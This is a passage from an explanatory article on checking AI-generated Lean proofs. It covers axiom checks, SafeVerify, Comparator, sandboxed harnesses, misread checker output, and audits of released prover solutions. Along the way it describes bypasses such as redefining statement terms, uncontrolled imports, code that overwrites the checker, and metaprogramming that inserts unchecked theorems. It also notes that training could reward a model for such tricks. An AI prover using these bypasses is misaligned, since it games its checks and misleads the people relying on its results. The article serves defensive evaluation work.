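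How a harness checks the list of axioms also matters. The `native_decide` tactic proves a statement by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. According to *verify_proof*, Axiom Math's documentation for its proof checker, Lean 4.28 and earlier record this dependence under fixed names such as `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Lean 4.29 reworked these axioms and gives them names that begin with the theorem's name. After the upgrade, a harness that searched for `Lean.ofReduceBool` would miss these proofs, much as a search for the old `sorry` warning would fail, but one that allows only the three standard axioms would still reject them.

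Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an invalid proof that got blue check marks because Lean's compiled code did not match its logic. However, `#print axioms` listed the extra `native_decide` axiom.

### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

A theorem can exist, pass a replay and use no forbidden axioms, and still be the wrong theorem. Rute's example with a redefined `+` was one case. Xu posted another, in which a few lines of code make Lean interpret `Real.sqrt` as the identity function, so `rfl` proves a theorem written as 2 = √2.

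GasStationManager ran the submitted proof through SafeVerify with a separate file that stated the theorem normally. SafeVerify rejected the submitted theorem for having the wrong type, because its statement was actually `2 = id 2`. An axiom check would have accepted it, since its axiom list was empty.

According to *SafeVerify*, the tool's own description, it works in this order:

1. Replay the contents of both compiled files through the kernel.
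2. For each declaration in the trusted file, find the one with the same name in the submission, and check that it is of the same kind (theorem or definition) and has the same type.
3. For each definition, compare the body as well, unless the trusted version depends on `sorry`.
4. Check that everything in the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

The third step stops a submission from redefining a term in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. It exempts definitions that depend on `sorry`, because some problems ask for an answer and their trusted file contains a placeholder such as `def answer : Nat := sorry` for the solver to fill in. This leaves a small gap, because a finished definition `g` that calls an unfinished definition `f` also depends on `sorry`, so the submission may change both.

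Problems of this kind have another weakness, which Axiom Math acknowledges in the documentation for its own checker. If a problem asks for the number of pairs of polynomials with some property, the solver could define `answer` as "the number of pairs with this property" and prove the theorem with `rfl`. Every declaration would match, and no check on the proof could reject it, because the kernel doesn't determine what counts as a proper answer.

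SafeVerify also doesn't replay imports. Carneiro noticed that a submission could import a second file that the submitter controls, and SafeVerify wouldn't check its contents. Code in that file could also run while the checker was loading it. GasStationManager had accepted this limit because SafeVerify was built for a website where each submission is a single file. Many benchmark harnesses also take single-file submissions, but the limit matters for a harness that lets a model write a whole project.

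Compiling a submission is itself risky because Lean code can run arbitrary programs during elaboration, including ones that overwrite the checker. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. It defends against this risk with three containers, none of which has network access. The model works in the first, the second compiles the proof with a clean copy of Lean, and the third runs SafeVerify. Only the proof's source text leaves the model's container, so a model that altered its own copy of Lean would gain nothing.

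Comparator has part of this separation built in. It compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof to a file. Outside the sandbox, it validates that file, replays the proof and compares the statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that accepts only proofs that pass Comparator, says that one still has to trust the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself.

### Reading the checker's own output

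A harness that calls one of these tools can still misread the reply. Axiom Math's checker returns Lean's messages in `lean_messages` and its own findings in `tool_messages`. In the documentation's example, the trusted statement is 2 = 2 and the candidate proves 1 = 1. The `lean_messages` field contains no errors, warnings or information messages, because the candidate is a valid proof of 1 = 1. The mismatch appears in `tool_messages`, and the overall result, `okay`, is false. A harness adapted from an older rule based on Lean's messages could easily keep reading only `lean_messages` and accept the proof.

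The same checker has a `permitted_sorries` option for proofs that rely on lemmas nobody has proved yet. It does not report errors or disallowed axioms inside the theorems listed there. If a harness added the target theorem to that list by mistake, the checker would still compare its statement but would not report a missing proof.

SafeVerify's text output can also be misread. It prints "Finished replay" for each file before comparing them, and "Finished." at the end if everything passes. It writes the details of a failure to a separate error stream. A harness that searched standard output for "Finished" would find it even when the comparison failed. The exit code is safer because it is zero only if all the checks pass. Neither mistake has turned up in a published harness, but both would be easy to make.

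### What the audits found

DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F solutions have received the most scrutiny. To check them, GasStationManager ported SafeVerify to Lean 4.9 and needed a trusted statement for each problem. Zhu suggested creating these statements by replacing the proofs in DeepSeek's own files with `sorry`. GasStationManager replied that this was not the safest practice in general, because a line inserted above the theorem could change the meaning of both copies, but thought it acceptable if DeepSeek had added nothing there. This audit would therefore have missed any statement that DeepSeek had altered.

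SafeVerify eventually accepted every solution except the `apply?` proof, 438 out of 439, and RexWang's separate run of `#print axioms` gave the same result.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, used SafeVerify to audit DeepSeek's 49 proofs, and all of them passed. He also read the formal statements alongside the informal proofs and found that slips in two of the statements had made the problems much easier than intended. DeepSeek's count therefore fell to 47 of 657.

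*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited every proof that the developers of three provers had released. The audit checked axioms, searched for banned tactics, tried to find counterexamples and scored how well each formal statement matches the original problem. It found 635 proofs to check, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`. All the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs used only the three standard axioms. The other 11 Kimina proofs used `native_decide`.

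DeepSeek's perfect result is consistent with the earlier audit. By August 2025, DeepSeek had withdrawn the file containing the `apply?` proof, which would explain why there were 438 proofs to check instead of 439.

The 11 Kimina proofs are not known to be wrong. If each of the 197 proofs solves a different problem in miniF2F's 244-problem test half, the score is 80.7% with those 11 and 76.2% without them. Benchmark designers therefore have to specify in advance whether they allow `native_decide`. SafeVerify rejects even a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 if it uses this tactic.

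The files released as the miniF2F proofs of the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, so there was nothing to audit. The prover's reported score may still be right, but outsiders can't check it from those files.

ProofGate also flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek test problems for a poor match between the formal statement and the original. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation. But the software and the experts may have flagged different problems, and the score comes from a language model's measure of textual similarity. The score is better suited to choosing statements for a person to read than to correcting a benchmark result.

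Faulty statements can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 provably defective problems, and neither solved any. After the statements were repaired by hand, DeepSeek's 7B model solved three and a Kimina model solved two.

OEIS Open allows a direct comparison of two strict checkers. Adamczewski ran all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through both:

| | Conjectures |
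|---|---|
| SafeVerify accepted | 147 |
| Comparator rejected some of these | −5 |
| Comparator accepted others that SafeVerify had rejected | +2 |
| Comparator accepted | 144 |

The checkers disagreed on seven of the 492 conjectures. Five of these disagreements were rejections, all involving conjectures whose Lean statements had what Adamczewski calls an unusual defect. In the other two, SafeVerify had run out of time or memory on valid proofs. None of the seven is described as a proof with a hole in it. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions.

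All these audits cover proofs that somebody chose to publish or submit. None has covered the 7B model's unpublished PutnamBench proofs or the attempts that receive rewards during training.

### What stricter checks cost

Xin and colleagues timed three strict checkers on 1,000 requests from Axiom Math's production service. Their own `verify_proof` had a median time of under a second. SafeVerify took about ten times as long and Comparator 99 times. Both reload the imports for every request, replay each declaration, and have further safeguards, such as Comparator's sandbox.

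`verify_proof` is faster because it skips the replay. It looks for the required theorem, compares its type with the trusted statement and checks its axioms, so it should reject the `apply?` theorem with the error "Missing required declaration". But Axiom Math states that the tool "trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly". If a submission used Lean's metaprogramming features to put an unchecked theorem into the environment, `verify_proof` could accept it. Xin and colleagues consider this trick rare in ordinary AI-generated proofs, and the documentation recommends slower tools for untrusted code. Its rarity is less reassuring when the tool is used in training, because a model rewarded for the trick would learn to use it more often.

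In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey thought that replaying a full environment suited high-profile results but not a training loop, and that laboratories would always put their own needs ahead of a common standard. But Rute thought a replay that left out trusted libraries such as Mathlib might be fast enough for training, with a complete replay every night or every week as a backstop. Ammanamanchi and colleagues want reward signals to use the strictest verification available.

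One compromise is to run Comparator only on the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts, since only those can be false accepts. As a rough estimate, suppose `verify_proof` takes half a second per attempt, so that Comparator takes about 50 seconds, and a training step has 1,024 attempts split among 64 workers, or 16 each. Each worker would need 8 seconds to check them all with `verify_proof` and about 800 with Comparator, nearly twice the 420 seconds that Milikic and colleagues measured for scoring a batch of that size. If `verify_proof` accepts one attempt in ten, each worker has about two proofs left for Comparator, which adds roughly 100 seconds. This saves less time when the model succeeds more often, because more proofs need the second check.

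The Lean Language Reference now lists the checks in sequence. The blue check marks in the editor, or a clean build, are enough for everyday work. `#print axioms` adds protection against unfinished lemmas and custom axioms. Running lean4checker with `--fresh`, which also replays imports, guards against bugs in how Lean handles the kernel's state and against simple attempts to bypass the kernel. The last check is Comparator, which the reference calls the "gold standard".

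The chapter says that Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk settings, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large rewards. But it also classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which would put every training run and benchmark in the group that needs strong protection. This leaves its advice for AI provers unclear. Lean's developers use Comparator to check every solution automatically on lean-eval, their public benchmark leaderboard, and a correct solution that passes has no other requirements to meet.

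Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend that benchmark writers state problems with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of leaving the proof as `sorry`. Lean then checks that the statement makes sense without adding the theorem to the environment, so a proof like `ex_attempt` would have no unproved copy of the theorem to cite.
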